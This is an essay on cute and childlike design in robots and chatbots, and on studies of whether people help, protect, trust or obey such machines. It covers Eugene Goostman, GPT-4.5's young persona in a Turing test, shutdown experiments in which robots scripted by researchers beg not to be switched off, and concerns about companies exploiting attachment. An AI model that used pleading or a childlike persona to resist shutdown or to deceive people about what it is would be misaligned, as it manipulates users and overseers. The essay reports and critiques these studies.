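Michio Okada, an engineer at Toyohashi University of Technology in Japan, made dependence on people a general design principle. In *Weak robots*, Okada (2022) argues that autonomous machines have many weaknesses anyway, so designers might moderately expose them instead of hiding them. His best-known example is the Sociable Trash Box, a mobile bin that cannot pick up rubbish. It wanders near litter until someone, often a child, puts the litter in.

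People help the bin partly because of its appearance. Toyohashi University of Technology reports that movement was also important, particularly movement towards the rubbish, which lets people see what the robot is apparently trying to do. Several bins moving together also attracted more children than one alone.

Hayashi writes in *Japan's Robots* that the robot bin "uses its weakness as a weapon" to coerce people into picking up litter. "Coerce" is too strong, since anybody can walk past the bin. The bin also doesn't mislead people about needing help, although its engineers chose not to give it an arm. People who help get a cleaner floor and, according to Hayashi, an odd sense of accomplishment. Okada describes the aim as a relationship in which both sides gain.

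The case is harder when the robot has no job. Panasonic worked with Okada on Nicobo, a small, round companion robot that has a tail and expresses itself through its eyes and movements. Panasonic (2021) quotes the project's leader as saying that convenient gadgets can make people, especially those who live alone, feel "less alive", and that a dependent companion would bring out their thoughtfulness. Panasonic's *Why the World Needs “Weak” Robots Like NICOBO* adds that people feel little involvement with machines that do everything unaided. That may be true of a robot vacuum cleaner, but helping the bin gets the floor clean, while helping Nicobo mainly benefits the owner by giving them something to look after. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much the owner enjoys it and what else they would have done with the time.

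### Eugene Goostman and the uses of a bad memory

Designers can also make a robot seem weak through what it says. Okada built conversational robots that sometimes forget an important word while telling children an old story, which gives the children a chance to supply it. A chatbot with no face can seem young only through its vocabulary, its mistakes and what it claims about itself.

Eugene Goostman was a chatbot that its programmers presented as a 13-year-old boy from Odesa, Ukraine. In June 2014 it took part in a Turing test that the University of Reading organised at the Royal Society in London. In this test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden machine and a hidden person and tries to tell them apart. Turing predicted that within about fifty years a machine would fool an average judge 30% of the time after five minutes of questions. Ten of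 the 30 judges took Eugene for a human, and the organisers announced that a machine had passed.

Eugene's persona as a teenage boy helped excuse the chatbot's weak answers. One of the programmers, Vladimir Veselov, explained that a boy of that age might claim to know anything but could not be expected to know everything. Like older chatbots, Eugene relied heavily on prepared replies, and when it had no good answer it could joke, change the subject or ask a question of its own. This would look evasive in an adult but normal in a bored teenager. When the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked an online version how many legs a camel has, it suggested a number between two and four, perhaps three, which a judge who believed Eugene was a boy could take for cheek.

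Eugene had another excuse besides his age. He was supposedly writing in a second language, which accounted for odd grammar. The contest didn't include a version of Eugene posing as an adult or a native speaker, so nobody can say how many of the ten judges were convinced by his age.

A young persona doesn't always invite care. Kismet's babyishness made people want to help it, while Eugene's age only made judges forgive its errors. Turing also used the idea of youth differently in the same 1950 paper, where he suggested building a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it. His suggestion is closer to Breazeal's plan.

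Later chatbots have done far better. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had people chat with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes and then pick the human. Participants picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the real person 73% of the time when the model had instructions to play a character who, like Eugene, was young. The character was also introverted, knew internet culture and used slang. With only minimal instructions, the same model was picked 36% of the time. ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, was picked 23% of the time, which makes Eugene's 33% look less impressive, although the two tests had different judges.

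The instructions changed tone, personality and age together, so the 37-point gap cannot be attributed to youth alone. The character also probably helped in a different way from Eugene's. Playing a laconic young person may have given GPT-4.5 a convincing reason not to show how much it knew, whereas Eugene needed an excuse for knowing too little.

### Characters of 2025 and 2026

Many recent AI products, including the bondu dinosaur and the Ropet Kamomo, put a language model behind a small or animal-like character. Gordoni's *Would These Cute Robots Win You Over?* describes Ai Me, shown at the 2025 Consumer Electronics Show, as a chat device with a round face and a childlike voice. Ai Me can also control smart-home devices, monitor a house and record video. Ongo, a desk lamp from Interaction Labs, has wide eyes and a cartoonish voice, and it learns about its users over time. The company hired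 Alec Sokolow, a co-writer of *Toy Story*, to help design Ongo's character, which it places between a pet and a concierge.

Software companies have done the same on screens. In July 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI added a cartoon red panda called Rudi to its Grok app. That October Microsoft gave its Copilot assistant an optional animated face called Mico, a soft blob that changes colour and expression during a spoken conversation. Neither product is only for children. A cute look does not require a childlike persona, since Copilot still answers as an adult would when it uses Mico.

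Other characters barely talk. Moflin, a palm-sized furry robot from the Japanese electronics company Casio, makes small noises and movements. Casio presents its personality as developing with the owner's attention, much as Bandai did with the Tamagotchi. Gordoni also describes Nékojita FuFu, a tiny faceless cat that sits on the rim of a cup and blows on hot drinks.

Designers also give larger machines some of these features. The Chinese company Fourier calls its GR-3 humanoid "Care-bot" and gives it blinking eyes that follow people and 31 pressure sensors to react to touch. DoorDash's delivery robot Dot, which travels at up to 20 miles per hour, looks in the direction it is about to go and makes eye contact with pedestrians when signalling them to cross. The eyes have a practical use, since pedestrians need to know what a moving vehicle will do next, but they can also make people fond of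 the vehicle, which an arrow giving the same information would not.

### What the designers want, and what the companies want

Roboticists often defend cuteness as a way to lower people's expectations of robots, which are high partly because of science fiction. Scassellati remarks in The Next Web that nobody expects a cute puppy to re-shelve books. This defense was fair for Kismet, which could only babble and looked as though it could do no more.

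The same argument is much weaker for today's chatbots. The article in The Next Web suggests that cuteness might matter less once robots are better at their jobs, though Scassellati expected it to last "quite a while". Robots' bodies are still clumsy, so a modest appearance can give a fair idea of what their hands can do. But a current language model can discuss almost any subject, so a babyish voice gives a poor idea of its abilities and might even lead people to underestimate a product. For example, someone who takes Ai Me for a toy could easily forget that it has a camera.

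Designers also want people to accept robots and not fear them. Breazeal contrasted Kismet with HAL, the menacing computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which she found eerie because its red light revealed nothing about what it was thinking. Scassellati makes educational robots cute so that children don't hesitate to play with them. The designer of Paro, a therapeutic robot seal, avoided cats and dogs because people know them well enough to notice what is wrong with a copy.

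Public acceptance is also a business goal. DoorDash needs people to tolerate its vehicles, and its vice-president Ashu Rege attributed the company's own wish to the machines when he told reporters that robots like Dot "want to be part of that family" of people and their pets. When floods in Los Angeles left a delivery robot struggling in debris, one person who posted about it online was sad for "her", and Gordoni reports that people have tried to help such machines with their tasks. When a passer-by frees a stuck robot, the company does not have to send someone to do it.

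Customers can become attached to a product without the seller planning it, and their attachment can be inconvenient for the seller. iRobot made its Roomba vacuum cleaner round to avoid getting stuck in corners and low to fit under sofas, without considering cuteness. When the company offered same-day replacements for broken machines, Scassellati recalls, unhappy customers wanted their own Roomba back.

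The engineering reasons do not justify every use of these techniques. Kismet was designed to look sad when alone because it was supposed to learn from the people it attracted. A toy that runs on a ready-made language model can work without a child's company. If it looks sad when the child leaves, the maker needs another justification, such as making the story more fun. The most obvious alternative explanation is that longer sessions are good for business. Ellie Sanoubari, a robot designer whom Gordoni quotes, supports a friendly appearance but warns that people may become dependent on such machines. She recommends being very open that they are machines, especially with children and in the care of older people.

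Cute design may also affect animals. People have bred dogs such as pugs and French bulldogs to have round heads, flat faces and prominent eyes, and many of these dogs struggle to breathe as a result. In *The Prevalence and Potential Problem of Cuteness in Zoomorphic Robots*, Voysey, Baillie and colleagues (2025) compared the baby-schema features of robot dogs with those of real breeds and warned that cute animal robots could have harmful consequences. A popular robot with a squashed face could plausibly make people want puppies with the same face. Voysey and colleagues describe their discussion of benefits and drawbacks as speculative, and testing this possibility would require evidence on whether robots change which dogs people buy. They propose that designers make animal well-being central to their work. One simple precaution would be to give robot dogs longer muzzles, which would still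 allow them to have big eyes.

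## Do people protect and look after cute machines?

People who find a robot cute tend to say they would look after it. Perugia, Ankersmit and colleagues (2026) measured this in *The ‘Aww’ Factor* using standardised photographs of the 251 robots in the ABOT database. In one online survey, 156 people rated how cute the robots were and the emotions they felt on seeing them. In another, 152 different people rated how much they would like to take care of each robot and how likely they would be to help or protect it. Each person rated about 50 robots on scales from 1 to 7.

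The team averaged the ratings for each robot. Average cuteness and average willingness to care had a correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean that either average perfectly predicted the other. Cuter robots also looked younger, which fits the baby schema. Cuteness had a correlation of −0.64 with the ages that people in an earlier study had guessed for the robots. Having a face mattered only a little (0.24), and looking human made no detectable difference. The database records whether a robot has a face but not the size of its forehead or cheeks, so the study can't identify which features people found cute.

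Perugia and colleagues then fitted a path model, which splits the relationship between cuteness and care into routes chosen in advance. They allowed for a direct route, a route through increased pleasant emotions such as delight, and a route through reduced unpleasant emotions such as irritation. The figures below are in points on the rating scales. The contribution of each indirect route is the effect of cuteness on the emotions multiplied by the effect of those emotions on care.

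| Route from cuteness to care | First step | Second step | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| More pleasant emotion | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.27 |
| Less unpleasant emotion | −0.43 | −0.32 | 0.14 |
| Direct | – | – | 0.21 |
| Total | – | – | 0.62 |

A robot that people rated one point cuter scored about 0.62 points higher on care, and in the model, emotions accounted for about two-thirds of this difference. However, ratings of cuteness and pleasant emotion had a correlation of 0.94, so participants may have answered both questions according to whether they liked the robot. The model also had as many numbers to estimate as the data supplied, so it would have fitted any set of ratings perfectly. Its good fit is therefore no evidence that it has the direction of cause and effect right.

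### Why averages look so orderly

The correlation of 0.77 holds across robots, not across individual people, who disagreed a great deal about which robots were cute. Shared views about which robots were cuter accounted for only about 22.5% of the variation in single ratings. The rest came from personal taste, some people's tendency to give high ratings, and chance.

Averaging removes most of this disagreement. About 31 people rated each robot for cuteness, and averaging their ratings divides the individual part of the variation by 31, from 77.5 to 2.5. The shared part stays at 22.5, so it now makes up 90% of the remaining 25. If one person adores a robot and another finds it creepy, their ratings largely cancel out and the average shows neither reaction.

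If the ratings of care were equally noisy, the correlation between one person's rating of a robot's cuteness and another person's wish to care for it would be only about 0.19. The correlation could be higher when the same person gives both ratings, because someone who finds a robot unusually cute may also be unusually keen to protect it. The study could not measure this, because different people rated cuteness and care. The same people did rate cuteness and emotion, and their individual ratings were still strongly linked.

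The study also cannot show that cuteness causes the wish to care, because it did not enlarge a robot's eyes while keeping the rest the same, as Glocker's team did with infants' faces. The cuter robots may have been smaller or photographed in friendlier poses. And participants could promise to protect a robot in a photograph without having to do anything.

Participants who were older, more empathic or quicker to attribute minds to machines reported a stronger wish to care. Perugia and colleagues suggest that cuteness may therefore influence children and people with dementia especially strongly, because they are more likely to anthropomorphize. This is plausible, but the study's participants were adults recruited online, with an average age of about 34.

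### A minute with a plush robot

Perugia and colleagues knew of only one experiment that directly tested whether a babylike design changes how people treat a robot. By their account, Shi Feng and colleagues (2025) filmed people spending one minute with each of five faceless plush robots and counted their caring and uncaring acts. The robots' bodies and voices varied in how babylike they were. People acted in caring ways more often and uncaring ways less often with the more babylike robots, although extra realism made less difference beyond a certain point.

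This experiment varied cuteness and recorded people's actions rather than their intentions. It also shows that a robot can prompt caretaking without large eyes. But it is fairly obvious what one is supposed to do with a soft, baby-shaped object that has a baby's voice, especially in front of a camera. People might cradle it for a minute as play and then forget about it.

### Switching a robot off

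A stricter test is whether people will spare a robot from apparent harm. Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues (2007), in *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!*, had people play the code-breaking game Mastermind with iCat, a 38-centimetre robot with movable eyebrows, eyelids and mouth. The written instructions warned participants that they would have to switch the robot off afterwards, and that this would permanently erase its memory and personality. When it was time to switch it off, iCat played lines begging to stay on. Participants turned a dial, and the robot's speech slowed until it stopped.

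All 38 people in the final analysis switched iCat off. They took an average of 34.5 seconds if it had made clever suggestions politely, and 11.8 seconds if it had made poor ones and insisted on its turn. Cleverer suggestions and politer behaviour both lengthened the delay, though each version had only 8 to 11 participants, and Bartneck and colleagues urge great care in interpreting the results. The experiment did not test the effect of cuteness or begging, because every participant met the same robot and it begged in every version.

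In *Do a robot’s social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching…*, Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018) tested how people respond when a robot begs not to be switched off. They had 85 people, nearly all students, plan a week and answer questions with the humanoid robot Nao for about ten minutes. A voice over a loudspeaker then told them they could switch the robot off if they liked. For half of them, Nao responded with "No! Please do not switch me off!" and said it was scared.

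Thirteen of the 43 people who heard the plea left the robot on, compared with one of the 42 who did not hear it. Some of those who left it on said they felt sorry for it or did not want to act against its will. Others were surprised, curious about what it would do next, or afraid of pressing the wrong thing. The different instructions may explain why everyone switched iCat off. Bartneck's participants knew from the start that switching the robot off was part of their task, while Horstmann's heard it as an option, or at least an ambiguous request.

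Nao was one of the four cutest robots in Perugia's survey, so Horstmann's experiment provides data for only the two cute columns in the earlier table of desk robots. The pleading clearly mattered, but the experiment can't show whether Nao's looks helped.

The experiment also varied what Horstmann and colleagues call the robot's social style, which was close to a childlike persona. With half the participants, Nao told jokes, claimed to have eaten a pizza as big as itself and said it was looking forward to its birthday, with cake and "many, many presents". With the others, it only recorded their answers. People liked the chatty robot better. Those who liked the robot more felt more stress after deciding whether to switch it off, but they were not significantly more likely to leave it on.

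Among people who switched off a pleading robot, those who had met the businesslike version hesitated longer than those who had met the charming one (14.4 seconds against 6.2). Horstmann and colleagues had expected the opposite. They suggest that an emotional outburst conflicted with people's impression of a machine that only did its job. If so, some of the delay was puzzlement rather than tenderness, and a charming manner may even make a plea less startling.

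### Striking a robot

Researchers have also asked people to hit robots. In *To kill a mockingbird robot*, Bartneck, Mubin and Al Mahmud varied how intelligently a robot behaved and recorded how people destroyed it. They reported several practical and methodological problems. According to a later paper by Kate Darling, a researcher at MIT, people struck the more intelligent robot fewer times.

In *Empathic concern and the effect of stories in human-robot interaction*, Darling, Nandy and Breazeal (2015) asked 101 people to watch a Hexbug Nano, a small toy that scuttles like an insect, and then strike it with a mallet. The toy moved for some participants and lay still for others, and some participants read a story about it first.

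One story introduced the toy as Frank, who was friendly, easily distracted and liked "to play and run around". The other called it only "this object" and said it had been around the laboratory, got out of the building the week before and behaved oddly since. People hesitated for an average of 3.5 seconds with no story, 5.4 seconds with Frank's and 6.1 seconds with the nameless object's. Whether the toy moved made no significant difference overall. The stories had their clearest effect when the toy lay still, raising the average hesitation from 2.6 to 6.5 seconds.

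The toy looked the same throughout, so the experiment did not test cute looks. Frank's story is a good example of a childlike persona in words, but it worked no better than the duller story. In an interview with Lalji (2015), *Can We Learn About Empathy From Torturing Robots?*, Darling emphasised that the name and backstory had a huge effect on highly empathic people. In her data, more empathic people did hesitate longer, but only when the toy had a story. The data don't show that the name or the playfulness was necessary, and any history at all may have been enough.

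Hesitation is also a doubtful measure of concern, because people can hesitate for other reasons. Riddoch and Cross (2021), in *Hit the Robot on the Head With This Mallet*, asked people aged 18 to 83 to give Pepper, a 120-centimetre humanoid, one hard blow on the head. The experimenter stopped them once they stood up to do it, then asked what they had been thinking. Of the 65 people whose interviews were analysed, 30 had been working out what the task involved, 25 were worried about the cost, 13 wondered how the robot might react, and 7 were considering how to do the most damage.

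Some participants in Riddoch and Cross's study felt protective of the robot Pepper. Five compared hitting it to hitting a child, and two to hitting a puppy. They mentioned its small stature and childlike voice, and one recalled an introductory video that gave its age as four. Others mentioned its big eyes. This is the most direct sign in these experiments that people connect a robot's childlike features with a duty not to hurt it. However, the study did not compare Pepper with an adult-looking robot, and people are not always right about why they feel something.

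Feeling protective of the big-eyed robot Pepper did not usually stop people from hitting it with a mallet when a researcher asked. Only three of the 65 participants refused, while 37 said they had not wanted to hit it but went along because they thought the experiment required it. Twenty mentioned giving it only a light tap, though they had been told to hit it hard.

### Children and Robovie

In *Robovie, You'll Have to Go into the Closet Now*, Kahn, Kanda and colleagues (2012) staged the mistreatment of a robot for children to judge. Ninety children, in equal numbers aged 9, 12 and 15, each spent 15 minutes with Robovie, a wheeled humanoid robot that a hidden operator controlled. It showed them around an aquarium, asked for help moving a ball out of its way, played a guessing game and offered a hug.

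A second experimenter then interrupted the game and told Robovie to go into a closet. The robot objected that this was unfair because it had not finished its turn. As the experimenter led it away by the arm, it said, "I'm scared of being in the closet", and added that it was dark in there and it would be alone.

In interviews afterwards, most of the children said Robovie had feelings and could be a friend. They thought it deserved fair treatment and that people should not harm it psychologically. But they thought people could buy and sell it, and that it had no right to vote or earn wages. The 15-year-olds were less inclined than the younger children to treat it as a being with feelings and moral claims, though more than half still did to some extent.

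Children who think people should treat a robot fairly but are allowed to sell it seem to place it between a person and a possession, perhaps close to a pet. Kahn and colleagues think such robots may come to form a new category.

Every child met the same robot with the same script, so the study did not vary cuteness or pleading. The researchers asked the same moral questions about putting a person and a broom in a closet, which gave them a baseline for the children's answers, but they did not compare Robovie with a robot of a different design. Robovie's persona was also only partly childlike, since it talked about coral like a museum guide and then protested like a small child. Because it gave reasons as well as displaying fear, a child who sided with it may have found its complaint about the unfinished turn convincing.

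Earlier research on AIBO, Sony's robot dog, shows how much the results depend on the question asked. In interviews with children, 76% gave answers that counted as granting AIBO moral standing, compared with 86% for a living dog. Of more than 3,000 posts in online forums about the robot, 60% attributed mental states to it, but only 12% gave it moral standing. Kahn and colleagues point out that the interviewers had asked whether it was all right to throw AIBO in the garbage or destroy it. A child could say no because it would be a waste, as it would be with an expensive computer.

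### Robots in the street

Outside the laboratory, much of the evidence is anecdotal. In 2009 Kacie Kinzer, a student at New York University, sent small cardboard robots called Tweenbots through a city park. Each had a smiling face, could only roll straight ahead and carried a flag stating its destination. Passers-by turned the robots around when they went the wrong way. But each robot had both a smile and a clear written request that took seconds to fulfil, so it is hard to tell how much the smile mattered. A comparison with a faceless box carrying the same flag would have helped to isolate its effect.

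The delivery robot stuck in the Los Angeles floods is weaker evidence, since Gordoni takes the story from a news report based on social media. Posting a sad video about a robot is different from rescuing it. Even a rescue would not show that cuteness was the reason, since people also help strangers push their cars out of snow.

### Saying goodbye to Moxie

People in the experiments had known the robot for only minutes, whereas some families had lived with their Moxie robot for years. Its maker, Embodied, sold it for $799 to help children, especially those with social and emotional difficulties, practise skills such as handling their feelings. Moxie was about 35 centimetres tall, with a soft surface for hugging and a large, expressive face that kept eye contact. Some adults also used it. Fortune (2022) quotes a letter to the company from a 30-year-old with depression and no friends, who wrote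 that "Moxie keeps me going".

In December 2024 Embodied, the maker of the children's robot Moxie, announced that it was closing because a funding round had fallen through. Moxie depended on cloud services, so without the company it would become a lifeless doll, according to heise online's *Networked children's robot Moxie AI dies because company is bankrupt*. Embodied expected this to happen within days (Axios, *Maker of AI robots for kids abruptly shutters*, 2024). It offered refunds only to people who had bought a Moxie in the previous 30 days (Latin Times, 2024).

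Parents then had to explain the closure to their children. Popular Science's *I love you… goodbye* describes videos of owners saying what might be their last words to the robot. Several show children in tears. According to AppleInsider, the loss "feels like a death of a family member" to a child. These reactions are better evidence of attachment than a few seconds of hesitation before switching a robot off, because nobody staged the situation and the children were losing something they used in daily life.

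The videos can't show how common such grief was, since families whose children weren't upset had little reason to post anything. They also can't show what about Moxie the children were attached to. Moxie had a cute face, but it also listened, told stories and answered whenever a child spoke to it. A child might miss those conversations just as much if they had come from a speaker with no face.

Embodied gained nothing from the tears, but another company could exploit this kind of attachment. A parent who would readily cancel a film subscription might keep paying for a robot to avoid telling a child that it will stop talking. The child would plead to keep the robot, so the company would not need to make the robot plead. Because the company would control the servers, it would have a strong position in any dispute over prices, and a stronger one as the child grew fonder of the robot. Attached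 owners can also provide free publicity, as the lonely customer's letter did. After the closure was announced, one owner posted a video expressing hope that Moxie would find new investors.

However, attachment does not guarantee a profit. When Moxie was launched, IEEE Spectrum's *Meet Moxie, a Social Robot That Helps Kids With Social-Emotional Learning* warned that social robots needed a better business case than becoming a "best friend" or part of the family. Perugia and colleagues list Jibo and Kuri among the cute robots that failed commercially. Owners develop most of their affection after they have bought the robot, while the company still has to pay for the servers. That affection therefore earns the company little unless it can keep charging for the robot or persuade owners to buy something more.

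## Do people trust, obey and confide in cute machines more?

People can want to protect a small robot without believing what it tells them, just as they protect toddlers without relying on their advice. How much a cute machine can influence decisions therefore depends on what else people assume about something that looks young. Psychologists have studied these assumptions mainly by looking at how people judge adults with babyish faces.

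### The babyface stereotype

*Do Babyfaced Adults Receive More Help?* (Keating, Randall and colleagues, 2003) reviews research from several countries in which people judged adults with unusually large eyes, full lips and round faces to be warm, but also weak, submissive, helpless and dependent. This babyface stereotype also includes honesty and naivety, which go together because someone too naive to plan a trick seems honest.

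The usual explanation is that people respond to adults who resemble children with habits that are useful for dealing with children. Keating and colleagues prefer the explanation that babyish features show that a person is no threat, which makes others more willing to approach. They point out that people see babyfaced adults as good at giving care as well as likely to need it, which would be odd if the face signalled only helplessness.

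The stereotype implies that a babyish face raises trust in a person's motives and lowers trust in their competence. Some of the research that Keating and colleagues review fits this. Courts ruled less often against babyfaced defendants accused of intentional wrongdoing. Students choosing among job applicants favoured babyfaced ones for work that needs warmth and mature-faced ones for work that needs leadership.

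If people apply the same stereotype to machines, they should confide in a childlike robot fairly readily, because people sharing a secret mainly worry that the listener will misuse it. They should be less willing to change their medicine on its advice. They should also be quick to do it a favour, since people tend to help those who seem weak. An experiment that measures only overall trust could miss all three effects, because gains in one kind of trust can cancel out losses in the other.

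### Lost résumés

Keating and colleagues tested whether strangers help babyfaced adults more. They took eight college yearbook portraits, two each of white men, Black men, white women and Black women, and made one version of each with eyes and lips 15% larger and another with them 15% smaller. They printed each version on a fictional job-seeker's résumé and attached the résumé to a stamped envelope addressed to an employer, with a note reading "MAIL TODAY".

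They then left 584 copies in shopping areas, markets and other public places, 408 in the United States and 176 in Kenya. Finders posted 38% of the résumés with babyish faces and 32% with mature faces, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With about 292 résumés of each kind, the data are compatible with anything from a 2-point advantage for mature faces to a 14-point advantage for babyish ones.

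The results varied a great deal between groups.

| Person on the résumé | Posted, babyish face | Posted, mature face |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 42% | 25% |
| Black men | 37% | 44% |
| White women | 36% | 33% |
| Black women | 40% | 25% |

Babyish features made a statistically significant difference for white men, and for women when the team combined the results for Black and white women. For Black men, the difference was small, in the opposite direction and not significant. Keating and colleagues suggest that finders may have thought a Black man would need a dominant manner to overcome prejudice in finance, but they proposed this after seeing the results. Each group also contained only two people, so something unusual about one portrait could have affected the pattern.

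Ninety-nine American students rated the babyish versions of the faces as weaker, more submissive, more naive and more honest. After the team adjusted for attractiveness, the differences in weakness and submissiveness remained significant, but those in honesty and naivety did not. The finders may therefore have responded more to apparent weakness than to apparent honesty, though eight faces are too few to establish this.

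The experiment is a useful benchmark because it measured real help from people who didn't know anyone was studying them. It also shows that modest effects are hard to detect, since researchers would need to drop about 2,000 résumés to have a good chance of confirming a real difference of six percentage points. Most experiments with robots involve far fewer people, though designers can exaggerate a robot's features by much more than 15%.

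### What a trust rating measures

People usually rate robots with babyish faces as more trustworthy. In *The effect of facial features on facial anthropomorphic trustworthiness in social robots*, Song, Luximon and Luximon (2021) varied the size and position of robots' eyes and mouths in an experiment with 270 people. Participants found faces with large eyes and moderately placed features the most trustworthy. In *When Trustworthiness Meets Face* (Song and Luximon, 2024), 211 people found round eyes more trustworthy than narrow ones.

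These ratings may not mean that people would rely on the robots. *Initial Trust in AI Agent* (Song, 2021), a doctoral thesis from the same research programme, divides the trustworthiness of a robot's face into four parts: capability, ethics, positive emotion and humanlikeness. A robot could get a high total on such a scale by seeming pleasant, even if nobody thought it especially capable. The total would then hide the conflict between pleasantness and capability that the babyface stereotype predicts.

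Making a robot's face more babyish doesn't always make it seem more trustworthy either. In another online experiment, 175 people rated pictures of five real robots whose facial proportions researchers had adjusted. The average trustworthiness rating rose only from 4.68 for the least babyish versions to 4.82 for the most babyish. The rating for Pepper, the humanoid that Riddoch and Cross asked people to hit, rose by about half a point, while the rating for Flobi, a robot head modelled on a little girl, fell by a quarter of a point.

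The same researchers collected ratings of 99 robot faces and found that the more babyish ones seemed more trustworthy, with a correlation of 0.48. Faces that seemed to show more positive emotion were also rated more trustworthy, with a slightly higher correlation of 0.54. A designer might therefore make a robot look just as trustworthy by giving it a pleasant expression as by giving it babyish features, such as a large forehead.

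### Round eyes and money

Barrow and Moore (2025) went beyond ratings in *The Influence of Facial Features on the Perceived Trustworthiness* by having 32 people play the Trust Game with a robot. In this game, a player receives tokens and decides how many to give to a partner. The tokens given are multiplied, typically by three or four, and the partner decides how many to send back. A player should therefore give a lot if they expect the partner to be fair and nothing if they expect to be cheated.

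The partner was Furhat, a robot head with a face projected onto a translucent mask. Barrow and Moore gave it eight faces, one for every combination of eye size (small or large), eye shape (narrow or round) and eyebrow thickness (thin or thick). Each participant saw all eight and rated them on five statements, such as "The robot has integrity", using a seven-point scale. The table shows the ratings, averaged over the two eyebrow thicknesses.

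| | Narrow eyes | Round eyes |
|---|---|---|
| Small eyes | 3.56 | 4.47 |
| Large eyes | 3.94 | 4.15 |

Round eyes raised trust by about 0.9 points when the eyes were small but only 0.2 points when they were large. Eye size had almost no effect on its own, which contradicts Song and colleagues' finding. Players also gave more tokens to faces with round eyes, and eye size again made no difference.

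The disagreement about large eyes may come from differences between the robots' faces. Babyish features may work well on a simple, cartoonish face but look wrong on one that is already very humanlike or very babyish. Participants told Barrow and Moore that Furhat's large eyes looked "very intense" or "alien", and the researchers concluded that they had probably made the eyes too big. Flobi's lower ratings also fit this explanation, but so few robots have been tested that it is only a plausible guess.

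The token results are stronger evidence than a rating, but they have limits. Participants saw one face after another within minutes, so they could hardly have missed the eyes changing, and some may have guessed the experiment's purpose. The financial stakes were low, since the reward for taking part was a chance to win one of two £25 vouchers. Barrow and Moore also didn't ask whether anyone found the faces cute, and the difference in trust may have come from round eyes looking babyish or from narrow eyes looking hostile.

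The Trust Game also tests only the part of the stereotype that concerns motives, because a player has to judge whether the partner will be fair. The robot needs no expertise, so the game can't show whether a babyish face makes people doubt its knowledge.

### Taking advice and doing favours

Health advice is a better test of competence. In 2006 Aaron Powers and Sara Kiesler had a humanoid robot give people health advice, and varied its voice and the proportions of its head. A male voice made the robot seem more knowledgeable, but less so when the pitch was raised. A short chin, a babyish feature, made the robot seem more sociable, but the height of its forehead had no such effect. People who thought the robot was knowledgeable or sociable were more likely to say they would follow its advice.

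This result fits the babyface stereotype. A designer who gives a health robot a short chin and a squeaky voice may gain some influence by making it seem friendly and lose some by making it sound ignorant. The net effect could differ between a robot that reminds people to drink water and one that tells them to stop taking a drug. However, Powers and Kiesler measured only what people said they would do.

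A robot needs no expertise to ask for a favour. *A Matter of Height* (Faber, Grishko and colleagues, 2025) tested such a request with a robot that looked like a small service table on wheels. Forty-four students each completed a task on a laptop, and a researcher told them the experiment was over. While they waited for their course credit, the robot rolled in with a tablet and asked them to answer 300 questions on it. They could refuse, or stop after any page of 25 questions. The robot was 95 centimetres tall for half the students and 132 centimetres tall, with an extra middle section, for the other half.

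Students answered an average of 132.9 questions for the short robot and 80.6 for the tall one, a difference of about two pages. Nearly equal numbers picked up the tablet (17 of 22 for the short robot and 15 of 22 for the tall one). After Faber and colleagues adjusted for the students' height and age, the difference in questions was only just significant (p = 0.05), so a somewhat different sample could easily have produced no clear result.

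It's also unclear whether cuteness was responsible. The short robot had no face, limbs or voice, and students rated both versions about equally warm and competent. But they reported less discomfort with the short one, so the tall one may have put people off. Some students called the short robot cute, and Faber and colleagues mention that it might have seemed vulnerable or childlike but say that nothing in their results indicates this.

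The students said they had kept answering because they wanted to help or were curious, or had stopped because they needed to study. None of them mentioned the robot's height. If height did affect how long they kept answering, it did so without their noticing, which fits the hidden-influence account of manipulation. But people often can't identify everything that affects their choices, and not every unnoticed influence is manipulative.

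Other research that Faber and colleagues review suggests that robots can influence people without having authority. In one experiment, people were more willing to follow a robot presented as a peer than one presented as an authority figure. In another, people responded earlier and faster to a robot's request to evacuate when it showed nervousness and fear. The display of emotion put pressure on people, but a fast evacuation would be in their interest. However, a person who spoke through a video robot had less authority when the robot was shorter than the listener.

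### A doll that approves of teasing

Children might be easier to influence than adults, because many of them think smart toys are trustworthy. *My Doll Says It's OK* (Williams, Breazeal and colleagues, 2018) studied 40 children aged 4 to 10 using My Friend Cayla, a talking doll that looks and sounds like a toddler. A researcher secretly controlled what the doll said.

Each child first watched five short videos asking whether an act was "OK or not OK". Two concerned moral wrongs, teasing and hitting another child, and three concerned ordinary rules, such as not standing up during story time. Some children then played noughts and crosses with the doll, some played with an adult, and a control group had no partner. When the children answered the questions again, the doll or the adult first called every act "OK".

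Children who heard the doll changed their answers to "OK" more often than the control group did. The difference was significant for the moral questions but not for the ordinary rules. The adult changed children's answers about rules but not reliably about morals. Only 12 children heard the doll, and the researchers ran several tests, so the pattern may not replicate. Some children also seemed to be testing the doll, and may have picked "OK" to see what would happen, without changing their minds about teasing.

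The doll completely failed to get children to disobey. A researcher gave each child a box with a treat inside, asked them not to open it, and left the room for up to five minutes. Once a minute, the doll or the adult encouraged the child to look, ending with "Look inside the box and let's see the treat."

| Who was with the child | Average wait |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 4 min 53 s |
| The doll | 4 min 58 s |
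| An adult | 3 min 51 s |

Six of the eight children who opened the box early were with the adult. Several children scolded the doll instead of obeying it. One moved the box away and said, "No Cayla, you're being very naughty." Williams and colleagues suggest that some children saw the doll as a younger child who hadn't learned the rules. Such perceived naivety is part of the babyface stereotype, and in this case it protected the children. The researchers expect a machine that looked or sounded like an adult to be more effective, but they didn't test one. They compared the doll with a real adult, who differed from it in far more than age.

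The children's ratings of the doll's intelligence and truthfulness did not correlate with how they behaved. One boy never went along with the doll's answers and often scolded it. He later rated it as always telling the truth and called it "a very nice doll", so a questionnaire alone would have made him look easy to mislead.

A group of small robots may exert more pressure than a single doll. In 2018 Anna-Lisa Vollmer and colleagues had children aged seven to nine judge which lines were the same length while three small Nao robots gave wrong answers. The children were right 87% of the time when alone but only 75% with the robots. Adults conformed to other people but not to the robots. In an earlier experiment that Williams and colleagues describe, adults conformed to Nao robots only when the right answer was ambiguous.

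Vollmer's study had no comparison group of children who faced three plain robots, so its results don't show whether Nao's cute looks made children more likely to conform. Children may conform to anything that talks confidently, especially when they are outnumbered.

### Telling a robot secrets

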